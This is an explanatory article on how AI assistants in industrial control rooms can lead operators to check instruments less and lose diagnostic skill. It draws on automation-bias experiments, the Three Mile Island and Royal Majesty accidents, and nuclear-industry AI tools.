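# Deskilling and complacency in control rooms that rely on an AI assistant

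## What do control room operators check, and what does an assistant change?

Small crews in control rooms run power stations, refineries, chemical plants, electricity grids and railways. They cannot see most of what they control, so they work out its condition from instruments, graphs of past readings and alarms. Software called an assistant can now do part of this work. It summarises, diagnoses or advises on the plant's state, and may or may not contain a language model. Its summary can become the first thing an operator reads about a problem, and sometimes the only thing. Researchers who study people and automation worry that operators may check the instruments less often than they should (complacency), and that over time they may lose the ability to diagnose the plant without help, or never acquire it (deskilling).

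### How a control room works

Sensors on the plant measure pressures, temperatures, flows and levels, and send the readings to a control system, a network of computers that also opens valves and starts pumps. In *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, a book chapter on operators' tasks, Kluge (2014) describes how the operator and the machine divide the work. The operator sets a target, such as the temperature of a blast furnace, and an automatic loop supplies the energy to reach it. The operator then watches the result and adjusts the target. Control rooms therefore used automation long before anyone added AI, and much of the operator's job is supervising it.

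A raw reading is a value, trend or indication that comes from the plant's instruments without an assistant's interpretation. Operators see raw readings on displays as numbers beside the pipes and valves in a diagram, as bar charts, and as trends, which are graphs of a value over the past minutes or hours. In many control rooms one operator has three or four screens, but some systems have 1,000 detailed displays and 20 overview displays. Operators can't keep all of these open, so they see only a small part of a very large plant at a time and can lose the broad view. Human factors researchers call this the keyhole effect.

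When a reading crosses a limit that engineers have set, the control system raises an alarm by lighting up a line on the screen and sounding a buzzer. The operator acknowledges the alarm, usually with a key or a mouse click, which confirms that someone has seen it but not that they understand it. The acknowledgement time is the time between the alarm's appearance and that confirmation.

Alarms reduce the burden of manually monitoring many equipment conditions and process variables, but alarm overload is one of the problems they bring, according to *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024) by IOGP, the oil and gas producers' association. Overload happens because the parts of a plant are connected, so one failure pushes conditions elsewhere out of their normal range, and each of those raises its own alarm. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant could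 make 500 alarm indicators change state in the first minute and more than 800 within two minutes. In *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, a study of a rail network's electrical control room, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues point to false alarms and alarm floods as major obstacles to diagnosing faults.

Operators also get information from sources other than their screens. Written procedures set out the steps for starting up, shutting down and dealing with known faults. Field operators walk the plant on rounds, take product samples and look for equipment that is starting to fail. Kluge describes the field operator as a "human sensor" who also checks whether the installed sensors are correct. At shift handover, the outgoing crew tells the incoming crew what is out of service, what they have changed and what they are watching.

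The plant responds slowly. An operator's action may have no visible effect for seconds or minutes, and some plants take days to start up. An operator who changes something therefore has to remember what should happen next and check later whether it did. Production pressure also complicates checking, because taking equipment out of service to find a fault reduces output.

### Monitoring as a search

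Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* reports a field study that tested a common assumption about normal operation, that operators spend most of a quiet shift waiting for a rare signal. Roth and three colleagues observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants. One had an older control room where almost all the instruments were analogue and hard-wired. The other was newer and somewhat more computerised.

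In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (2000), Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns concluded that the hard part of monitoring was deciding which findings mattered against a noisy background and following them up, not spotting a faint abnormal sign against a still one, as had been assumed. To do this, operators reduced meaningless changes on the interface, made important information stand out and created information that the designers had not provided. Roth calls this "finishing the design". For example, an operator might tighten the alarm limit around one value that matters that night, so that a small change sets off a signal.

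The study also describes monitoring as "knowledge-driven". Operators use what they already know to decide what to check next, and each check adds to that knowledge. For example, an operator who knows that a maintenance crew worked on a pump this morning will check its readings this afternoon, even though nothing on the screen has drawn attention to them.

In a follow-up, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) tested whether this was a habit of old control rooms by watching eleven operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based one. The operators used largely the same strategies as before, but in most cases carried them out through different behaviour. An earlier conference report on the same observations, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, adds that operators regulated their own workload to keep it manageable.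 It also suggests that the computer-based room demanded more knowledge of the interface itself, as distinct from the plant. Dials on a hard-wired panel stay in fixed places, but an operator at a computer has to know which display to call up and how to narrow many possible views down to the ones that fit the situation.

These observations from three nuclear plants in normal operation show what operators do, but not how often their search catches a real fault. They give some reason to think that operators adapt, since operators kept the same strategies through a large change of technology. Operators can also reject what designers offer them. *Control Room Monitoring of Process Conditions* reports that staff at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada left a display set for plant upsets unused because it lacked the information they needed. However, computer screens only changed where operators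 looked for readings, while an assistant can take over deciding which readings to check.

### When a raw reading misleads

Raw readings can be wrong too, as in the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened, as it should, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but it then failed to close and cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed it had closed and did not heed other indications, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

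A second reading led the operators to worsen the accident. They wanted to keep the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure, from filling completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that without this cut the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open.

The President's Commission recorded that the same valve had stuck open a year earlier and that the plant installed the light after that incident. The light was meant to show the valve's position but did not measure it. A "raw" reading is one that no assistant has interpreted, but an engineer has still decided what to measure and which wire to connect to the lamp.

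Other evidence was available that morning, but it was hard to get at. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms ran more than an hour late and jammed at one point. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. This is a fair argument for an assistant, because software that compared the valve light with the other readings might have alerted the operators to the conflict. But software that treated the light's signal as the valve's position would have displayed "relief valve closed", and an operator reading that would have had even less reason to ask what the light actually measured.

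Later incidents show operators handling conflicting or faulty readings badly without any AI. *Command and Control*, a blog article for the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lochbaum, 2016), describes how two gauges for the same water basin at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire differed by about a foot in November 2012. One showed the level below the legal minimum. The operators decided that this gauge had failed, but five weeks later workers found that the other gauge was the faulty one. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut in October 2015, operators who were losing reactor cooling water checked the tank it was leaking into, but the gauge read minus 9 percent because pressure in the tank was pushing down the gauge's float. They took about three hours to recognise the leak, and some 16,570 gallons escaped.

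These cases show that operators without an assistant sometimes skip checks, explain away signs of trouble, or check carefully and get a false answer. Lochbaum selected the cases as warnings, so they do not indicate how common such mistakes are. Any assessment of an assistant still has to compare operators who use it with real operators who work without one, rather than with an imaginary operator who reads every dial correctly.

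### One pressure fall, followed twice

Suppose a storage tank holds a flammable solvent under a layer of nitrogen, which keeps air out. An automatic controller lets in more nitrogen whenever the pressure drops. The pressure is normally 20 millibars above atmospheric, and the low-pressure alarm sounds at 10. One night the vent valve on the tank's roof begins to leak. At first the controller makes up the loss, so the nitrogen flow rises while the pressure stays the same. Once the nitrogen valve is fully open, the flow can't increase any further, and as the leak worsens the pressure falls by 4 millibars an hour. At that rate, the alarm will sound two and a half hours after the pressure starts to fall.

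In a control room with instruments and alarms but no assistant, an operator checking the overview displays an hour and a half into the fall sees a pressure of 14 instead of the usual 20. The operator opens the trend, which shows a steady decline. A second gauge on the tank agrees with the first, so a faulty gauge is unlikely. The liquid level is flat and the transfer pump is off, so nobody is drawing solvent out and leaving more room for the gas. The night is too mild for cooling to explain the fall. Plenty of nitrogen is flowing in but the pressure is still dropping, so gas must be escaping. The operator radios the field operator, who goes to the tank and hears the vent hissing. If the operator had missed the low reading, the alarm would have sounded an hour later, leaving less time for the same search.

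With an AI assistant, the operator sees a new line in the assistant's summary twenty minutes after the tank pressure starts to fall: "Tank pressure falling slowly, probable cause a leaking vent valve, field check recommended." The operator sends the field operator, who finds the leak.

| What the operator needs to know | Where the operator looks without an assistant | What happens to that look after the summary |
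|---|---|---|
| Is anything changing? | Overview display, then pressure trend | Disappears |
| Is the gauge right? | Second pressure gauge | Disappears |
| Is there an ordinary cause? | Liquid level, pump status, outside temperature | Disappears |
| Where is the gas going? | Nitrogen flow and valve opening | Disappears |
| Is the vent really leaking? | Field operator at the tank | Remains, if the operator sends someone |
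| Has the pressure reached its limit? | Alarm and acknowledgement | Remains, but the operator already has an explanation |

In the second version, the summary was correct and the crew found the leak more than an hour sooner. A plant manager would be right to count that as a gain, and the operator can spend the time saved on another part of the plant.

But the checks that the summary replaced did more than find the leak. While opening those displays, the operator would also have seen the readings of neighbouring tanks and how nitrogen flow behaves when a vent leaks, and would have practised ruling out causes in order. On another night the summary may be wrong or omit the tank, and those checks would reveal the error. An operator can still open every display after reading the summary, but nothing in the control room requires it, and each correct summary makes it seem less necessary.

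### Four terms, applied to the tank

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than the situation warrants, so that its failures can go unnoticed. If a tank of flammable solvent warrants opening the pressure trend, and the operator has stopped opening it after such summaries, the operator is complacent even on nights when every summary is right. It is hard to say how much checking is warranted. Nobody could check every statement about every pump, and an operator who skips a trivial one is using time sensibly. Unless somebody decides beforehand how much checking a given statement deserves, it is easy to call an operator complacent just for not looking at the right thing when something went wrong.

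One measure of checking is the verification rate, the share of the assistant's statements that an operator checks against raw readings before acting. The tank summary contains two statements about the plant, that the pressure is falling and that the vent valve is the probable cause. An operator who opens only the pressure trend has verified one of the two, a rate of 50 percent. The unverified statement is the diagnosis, which is harder to get right, so the rate somewhat overstates how thoroughly the operator checked.

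*Automation bias* is relying on an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing the information oneself. For example, a summary attributes a fault to the vent valve, but the same screen shows zero nitrogen flow, which points to a failed nitrogen supply. An operator who sees the zero and still orders work on the vent has let the summary outweigh the evidence. Automation bias overlaps with complacency when the operator never checks the nitrogen flow because the summary seemed to be enough, and researchers do not always separate the two.

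*Deskilling* is losing the ability to do a task unaided, or never acquiring it, because the assistant does the task. Testing for it requires switching the assistant off and asking the operator to explain the falling pressure from the readings alone. An experienced operator may be complacent and still pass easily. A new operator who has always had the assistant may fail even after checking every summary carefully, because comparing a statement with a reading takes less knowledge than working out which readings to compare.

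*Situation awareness* is knowing the plant's present state, what it means and where it is heading. For the tank, this means knowing that the pressure is 14 millibars, that gas is escaping and that the alarm is an hour away. The assistant may well help here, because an operator who has read a correct summary knows more about the tank than one who has not yet noticed anything. But this awareness depends on the summary's accuracy and covers only what the summary contains. If the summary leaves out the nitrogen flow, the operator might know nothing about it.

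An assistant can improve some parts of operators' performance while weakening others. After a year of accurate summaries, a crew could have better situation awareness on most nights but verify fewer of them and be less able to diagnose faults alone. A plant that measured only situation awareness would miss both declines.

### What plants use in late 2026

*IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations this year and that most had taken it, according to excerpts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The language models search documents and, the article says, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations", so this adoption does not mean that most American control rooms have an AI assistant.

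One of these tools, Neutron, is deployed at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Its maker, the Californian company Atomic Canyon, announced the commercial installation in November 2024. Neutron works on a station's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. According to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM, the plant's owner wanted to cut the time it takes to find a document from hours to seconds.

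NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, runs on the same platform and searches knowledge from across the industry. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reported that NIVA launched in August 2026, after a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, the operator of 21 reactors. One part answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and another finds accounts of similar events at other plants. A third, for troubleshooting, was still in development at the launch, with a pilot planned for later that year. Nuclearn, a competitor with more than 65 US partners, sells tools for searching records and preparing regulatory paperwork.

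None of this software summarises the live state of a plant, so it is not yet strictly a control room assistant. But Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* describes NIVA as a way for plant operators to use documents in decisions and problem-solving. An operator who notices a slow fall in pressure and asks what caused such falls elsewhere will get a list of possible causes. The software has then done part of the diagnosis, although the operator still found the fall and read the instruments.

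PRO-AID, from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, interprets live data. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how the software compares real-time readings with a computer simulation of how the plant should behave. A mismatch indicates a fault, and the software uses the pattern of mismatches to list possible faults with a probability for each. In the newer version, a language model explains the result in ordinary language and answers operators' questions about the system and its sensors. Another program, between the diagnostic software and the language model, restricts the model to what the data and the physics support, so that it does not invent faults.

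Judging by the published evidence, PRO-AID with a language model is a prototype. Argonne's engineers tried it at a test facility for components of sodium-cooled reactors, where it diagnosed a faulty sensor. This is useful because the software did what the second gauge did for the operator in the tank example. But the test covered only the software, so it cannot show whether a crew that used PRO-AID every day would keep looking at the sensors. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* described a plan to offer the tool to new plants, and possibly to older ones.

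Commercial suppliers are also developing AI assistance for operators. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) describes a collaboration that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, a maker of training simulators, announced in October 2026. Nuclearn intends to use simulator data to help build "AI-assisted operator decision support". GSE will add AI to its simulators to explain the plant's physics during training sessions. Future operators may therefore encounter an assistant while they are still developing their diagnostic skills.

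Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about running a nuclear plant in the short or long term, and expects people to stay involved for a very long time. His remark appears in IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the *IEEE Spectrum* article. This reassurance is about who acts, but operators can keep making the decisions while checking the plant less. In the tank example, the operator made every decision but no longer made four of the six checks on the plant.

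## Why do operators check instruments less when an assistant is usually right?

The operator in the tank example dropped those checks without being told to, and even a diligent operator can do the same. Researchers explain this mainly by how people divide their attention when they have several tasks and one seems to be going well without them.

### How checking fades

Control room operators usually have several jobs at once. While the tank pressure falls, an operator may also be starting a pump, answering a radio call and writing up the shift log. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) describe how psychologists model attention as a limited supply. Early theories treated it as a single pool. Later ones divide it into separate pools for seeing and hearing, and for words and spatial information, and performance drops when tasks overload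 any one of them. So an operator can talk on the radio while watching a trend fairly comfortably, but has to read a summary and a trend one after the other because both need the eyes.

Checking takes effort too. To test the assistant's claim that a vent valve is leaking, the operator has to go back through the tank's readings and compare them. This takes a minute or so, and each display the operator opens covers another one, hiding some other part of the plant.

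An operator opens the trend to check the assistant's summary and finds the slow decline it described. After fifty checks like this, all confirming the assistant, the operator expects its next statement to be right too. This expectation is trust, and it makes complacency more likely. Complacency is a way of behaving rather than a belief, so an operator with a low opinion of the assistant may still skip checks on a busy night. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, treat a person's general tendency towards complacency as similar to trust but distinct from it.

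When the assistant is usually right, operators shift their attention to where it seems more useful. An operator who used to spend a minute checking the pressure trend now spends it on the pump, and on most nights this is better for the plant.

Eventually the assistant makes a mistake, such as blaming the vent valve when the nitrogen supply is failing. If nobody opens the nitrogen display and the supply recovers by itself, nobody ever finds the error. The operator believes the assistant was right again and sees even less reason to check next time.

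### Three tasks at once

If this account is correct, people should miss more of an automated system's failures when they have other work to do and when the system's behaviour gives them no reason to keep looking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested both ideas in two experiments. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They had to track a target by hand, manage the fuel, and supervise an automated routine that watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, all at the same time. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed.

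For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high throughout. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. Participants with the constant routine detected 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82 percent for those with the variable routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught nearly all the malfunctions the routine missed, whether or not its reliability was constant.

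People noticed the failures when monitoring was their only task, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the failures were too hard to see. They stopped noticing them when they had something else to attend to.

The experiment only partly fits the case of a control room assistant that is usually right. It compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied, and some of the constant routines missed a large share of malfunctions. It is good evidence that people check less when automation behaves consistently, but weaker evidence that they check a 99 percent reliable assistant less than a 90 percent reliable one. The finding should still apply to an assistant that is nearly always right, because such an assistant is also consistent. But operators may check a consistently mediocre assistant no more than a good one, which would leave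 the plant with frequent errors and little checking.

Failures were also frequent in these sessions, whereas a control room assistant might make a serious error only once in several months. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to that situation by having participants monitor for a single failure. With several tasks to do, only about half the participants caught it, though this figure is rough because each person contributed just one hit or miss. The result suggests that the frequency of failures did not cause the misses in the earlier experiment. If anything, a rare failure is harder to prepare for.

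*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review explains complacency mainly in terms of attention, which is limited even in experts.

### Looking without noticing

Moving readings to where operators are already looking does not necessarily stop them from missing failures. In the same kind of simulation, Duley and colleagues superimposed the monitoring display on the tracking display, so that participants following the target by hand were also facing the system gauges. Participants still missed failures of the automation, which suggests that the explanation so far, that operators miss failures because they don't look, is incomplete.

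A common response to worries about an assistant is to show the raw readings beside its summary, so that operators can check the summary more easily, without opening a display. But an operator who is thinking about the pump can have the pressure trend in full view and not take it in. This also makes the verification rate harder to measure. A computer log can record that someone opened the trend, and an eye tracker, which researchers have used with air traffic controllers, can record that someone looked at it, but neither shows whether the person compared the trend with the assistant's statement.

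### When is a check worth making?

Moray and Inagaki argued that checking a reliable system less often may be sensible. If a system rarely fails, a person with other work should check it only rarely, and even someone who checks at the ideal rate will miss some failures that come and go between checks. Missed failures therefore don't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often than that.

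Their objection applies to the 1993 figures, which record how many failures people detected, not how often they looked. The comparison between groups partly addresses it. Participants with the variable routine had the same three tasks and caught 82 percent, which shows that much better monitoring was possible under that load. Their tracking or fuel management may have been worse as a result, in which case it is debatable which group divided its attention better. The objection is less convincing for participants whose routine was constantly poor, since frequent failures should have given them every reason to check more.

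A simple formula gives a standard for a single check. The check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the assistant's statement contains an error that matters, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss that finding it avoids, and c is the cost of checking.

As an invented example, let d be 0.8, L be 2,000 minutes of lost production, and c be 1 minute.

| Chance of an error that matters (p) | Average gain from one check (p × d × L) | Cost (c) | Does the check pay? |
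|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |
| 1 in 1,600 | 1 minute | 1 minute | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 minutes | 1 minute | No |

An operator who skips the check at 1 in 10,000 is using time well, and it would be unfair to call that complacency. But the result depends heavily on L. If the error could lead to a fire and the loss were a hundred times larger, the average gain from checking at 1 in 10,000 would be 16 minutes, and the check would easily be worthwhile. The illustration is also based on a minute of the operator's attention being worth the same as a minute of production. In a large plant the production minute is probably worth more, which would make checking worthwhile more often than in the table.

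In practice, operators don't know p. They estimate it from the errors they have seen, and they see fewer errors when they check less.

Suppose, in the same example, that the true figure is 1 in 1,000, which makes checking worthwhile. Over 500 shifts, at twenty statements a shift, the assistant makes 10,000 statements, and ten of them contain an error that matters. An operator who checks every statement finds about eight of the ten. That gives an estimate of 1 in 1,250, which is slightly low but still high enough to justify checking. Another operator checks one statement in ten and on average finds fewer than one error. If that operator counts every unchecked statement as correct, the estimate falls to about 1 in 12,500, well below the break-even rate, and checking no longer seems worth a minute. The second operator's experience leads to the wrong answer because it leaves out most of the errors.

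A more careful person would divide only by the 1,000 statements checked, which removes the bias, but the estimate would then depend heavily on chance. With these numbers, about 45 percent of operators who made 1,000 checks would find no errors, and they might reasonably conclude that the assistant doesn't make any.

Operators discover some unchecked errors anyway, for instance when an alarm goes off or a field operator finds the vent valve closed and in good condition. These discoveries correct the operator's estimate of the assistant's reliability, sometimes only after serious harm. Most of the errors that stay hidden happened to do no harm, and an operator can learn from them only by checking.

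Operators can therefore start out with good reason to check rarely and continue after that reason no longer holds. Assistants change with software updates, sensors age, and crews run the plant in new ways, so p can rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without any announcement. An operator who rarely checks is unlikely to notice the change.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* was an attempt to supply the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. The model applies to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so that people's monitoring can be compared with the best possible. The researchers applied it to data from earlier experiments and concluded that complacency did not fit the pattern. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation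 did incur higher penalties, as complacency would predict, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

In their model, the best strategy was also the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas in the formula above it depends on p. This contrast shows how much the answer depends on the consequences included in the calculation. A missed malfunction in a computer simulation harms nobody, so a participant could become more efficient across all the tasks while monitoring in a way that no one would accept for a tank of solvent. The model is a reason to be careful about inferring complacency from detection scores, but people still missed the failures.

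### Is complacency only a label?

A more basic criticism is that the word "complacency" explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such a model replaces one large label with another instead of breaking it down into measurable parts, that it cannot be falsified, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for.

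The second charge is easy to recognise in accident investigations. An investigator attributes an operator's missed failure to complacency, then cites the missed failure as evidence of complacency. No observation could disprove such a circular explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus less on uncertain, inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

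Critics had raised similar objections to situation awareness, mental workload and trust, and other researchers defended all three concepts. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that the concepts can be measured through behaviour, physiology and self-reports. They added that the concepts are distinct from performance, because a person may understand a situation well and still perform badly. The reply is fair for situation awareness, which an experimenter can test by stopping a simulation and asking questions. It gives less support to the concept of complacency, which it was not written to defend.

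The concept of complacency is easier to defend when it is defined more strictly. Merritt and colleagues define it as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance", which is close to what Moray and Inagaki wanted. Under this definition, an operator who missed a failure might have done nothing wrong. Wang and Pinto take an engineer's view and place complacency among the hidden states that designers use in models of human operators. They observe that many such states are hard to define precisely or measure directly, but consider them useful for designing and testing systems despite the controversy.

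Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies most strongly to judging operators "complacent" after an accident. It doesn't undermine the 1993 result, because the gap between the two groups is the same size whatever it is called. In a control room, the criticism is a good reason to count checks, using the verification rate, before attributing an attitude to anyone.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

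The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995, carrying 1,509 people. The next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed they were. Nobody was hurt, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

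A satellite navigation (GPS) receiver supplied the ship's position to an autopilot and to a map on the radar screen. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable from the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's compass heading and speed, with no allowance for wind or current. It marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates while an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship sideways. The error grew by about half a mile an hour for more than 34 hours.

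The receiver did give a warning: it chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what these letters meant and regularly went to the receiver to copy the ship's position onto a paper chart, but all of them testified that they never saw the letters. This is close to what happened in the superimposed-display experiment, except that the officers were licensed and experienced and had a good reason to look at the instrument.

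The master, the ship's captain, required the officers to plot the position by hand every hour. They took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that supplied the map, so the chart and the map were bound to agree even if the receiver was wrong. An automatic alarm had the same weakness. It was meant to sound when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. Once the GPS receiver was also estimating the position, both figures came from the same compass and speed readings, so the alarm did not sound. A control room operator would have the same problem when checking an assistant's summary against a graph that the assistant had drawn from its own processed data.

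The ship also carried an independent instrument, a Loran-C receiver, which works out position from radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. By then the gap should have been well over ten miles, and the NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C had malfunctioned. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers. The second officer said he treated the Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS.

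Other signs appeared on the last evening. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about when and where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for port. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the ship struck.

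The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge among the probable causes, along with inadequate training by the cruise line, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It suggested that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have come to believe they no longer needed two independent sources of position. Its report cites the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues as evidence that people generally monitor automation poorly.

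Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retell the voyage from the crew's side and argue that the NTSB was too ready to blame the officers' motivation. They distinguish data that was available from data that a person could realistically observe. The letters "SOL" and "DR" were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, on a small screen on a chart table behind a curtain. An officer who came to read the position could easily miss them. Comparing two sets of coordinates without plotting them is also hard mental work. The master visited the bridge, looked at the chart and the map, and changed nothing, which probably reassured everyone further. Lützhöft and Dekker also question the point of installing a warning system if relying on it is a mistake.

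They also describe how the crew had learned what a GPS failure was like. In earlier months the ship's structure had sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes. The map jumped about on the screen and the position alarm usually sounded. In February 1995 the cruise line had the antenna moved, and the problem mostly went away. The officers had therefore seen obvious failures, then hardly any for four months, but never one that left the map steady. The operator in the illustration has the same problem, because he or she judges the assistant only by the errors that have come to light.

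Neither account establishes how common such habits were. Investigators write about the ship that ran aground, but other crews may have skipped the same comparison for years without harm. The laboratory explanation doesn't fit perfectly either. Participants in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do, whereas the officers had little to do for long stretches of the ocean crossing. The autopilot's manual included a warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, which suggests that boredom plays a part as well as competing tasks. The experiment's half-hour sessions may have been too short for participants to get bored.

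Whether it was reasonable not to check depends partly on how often an unnoticed loss of signal would lead to a grounding. Suppose that comparing the two receivers cost $10 of an officer's time and had an 80 percent chance of revealing a lost signal. If every unnoticed loss led to a $7 million grounding, the comparison would be worth making whenever the chance of a loss was above 1 in 560,000. If only one unnoticed loss in a hundred did, the threshold would be 1 in 5,600. Three and a half years is about 30,000 hours, so even a spotless record could have justified skipping an hourly comparison only in the second case. But the officers did not need to compare the receivers every hour, because a broken cable stays broken, and by the second day the error was many times larger than the disagreement of a mile or less that they considered normal. One comparison in each four-hour watch would have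 given them several chances to find it.

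## What happens when the assistant's account is wrong or leaves something out?

An operator who relies on an assistant may fail to act on a problem because the assistant did not mention it, which is called an omission error. The operator may also act on the assistant's wrong advice even though other readings contradict it, which is called a commission error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes these as the two most common forms of automation bias.

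In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes giving students two reactor scenarios that illustrate the difference between omission and commission errors. In the first, the gauges suggest that the core is overheating, but the computer has raised no alarm. A shift supervisor who waits for the computer and leaves the reactor running makes an omission error. In the second, the computer sounds an alarm, reports that the coolant flow has failed and recommends an emergency shutdown, but the gauges look normal. A supervisor who shuts the reactor down without reading the gauges makes a commission error, and thousands of residents may lose electricity for hours.

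Omission errors are harder to guard against than wrong statements. When the assistant states something wrong, the operator at least knows what to check, but to find a problem it has left out, the operator has to look at readings that nothing has drawn attention to.

### Wrong advice in the cockpit

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes a simulation in which pilots had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. The electronic checklist pointed to one engine, but the ordinary instruments suggested that the other was in worse condition. Seventy-five percent of the pilots with the electronic checklist followed it and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those with a paper checklist who made the same mistake.

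In a 1998 simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots missed 55 percent of the problems that the automation failed to report, and the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss them. Every pilot also shut down an engine when a false warning appeared.

A high miss rate doesn't prove that the automation caused the misses, because people without automation overlook things too. An experiment that Skitka reported in 1999 tested whether automation caused misses by giving the same events to people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, each a little over eight minutes long. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges went into a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do.

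The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed an average of 0.18, or 3 percent. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

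The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But someone who looked only at total scores would not have seen that students with the aid had largely stopped noticing what it left out.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94 percent of events, but they estimated about 81 percent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Students who gave higher estimates of how often its instructions were wrong made fewer errors. Suspicion may have led them to check the aid, or their estimates may have been higher because they had caught more of its mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

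In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling students that they must verify made no difference. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but had no effect on omissions. The co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems, so they may have been busier than a second operator on a quiet shift.

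### Not looking, or not believing?

An operator can follow wrong advice without looking at the gauges, or can read the gauges and decide that the assistant is more likely to be right. The remedy depends on which is happening. Making readings easier to open might help an operator who isn't looking at them, but not one who has read and dismissed them.

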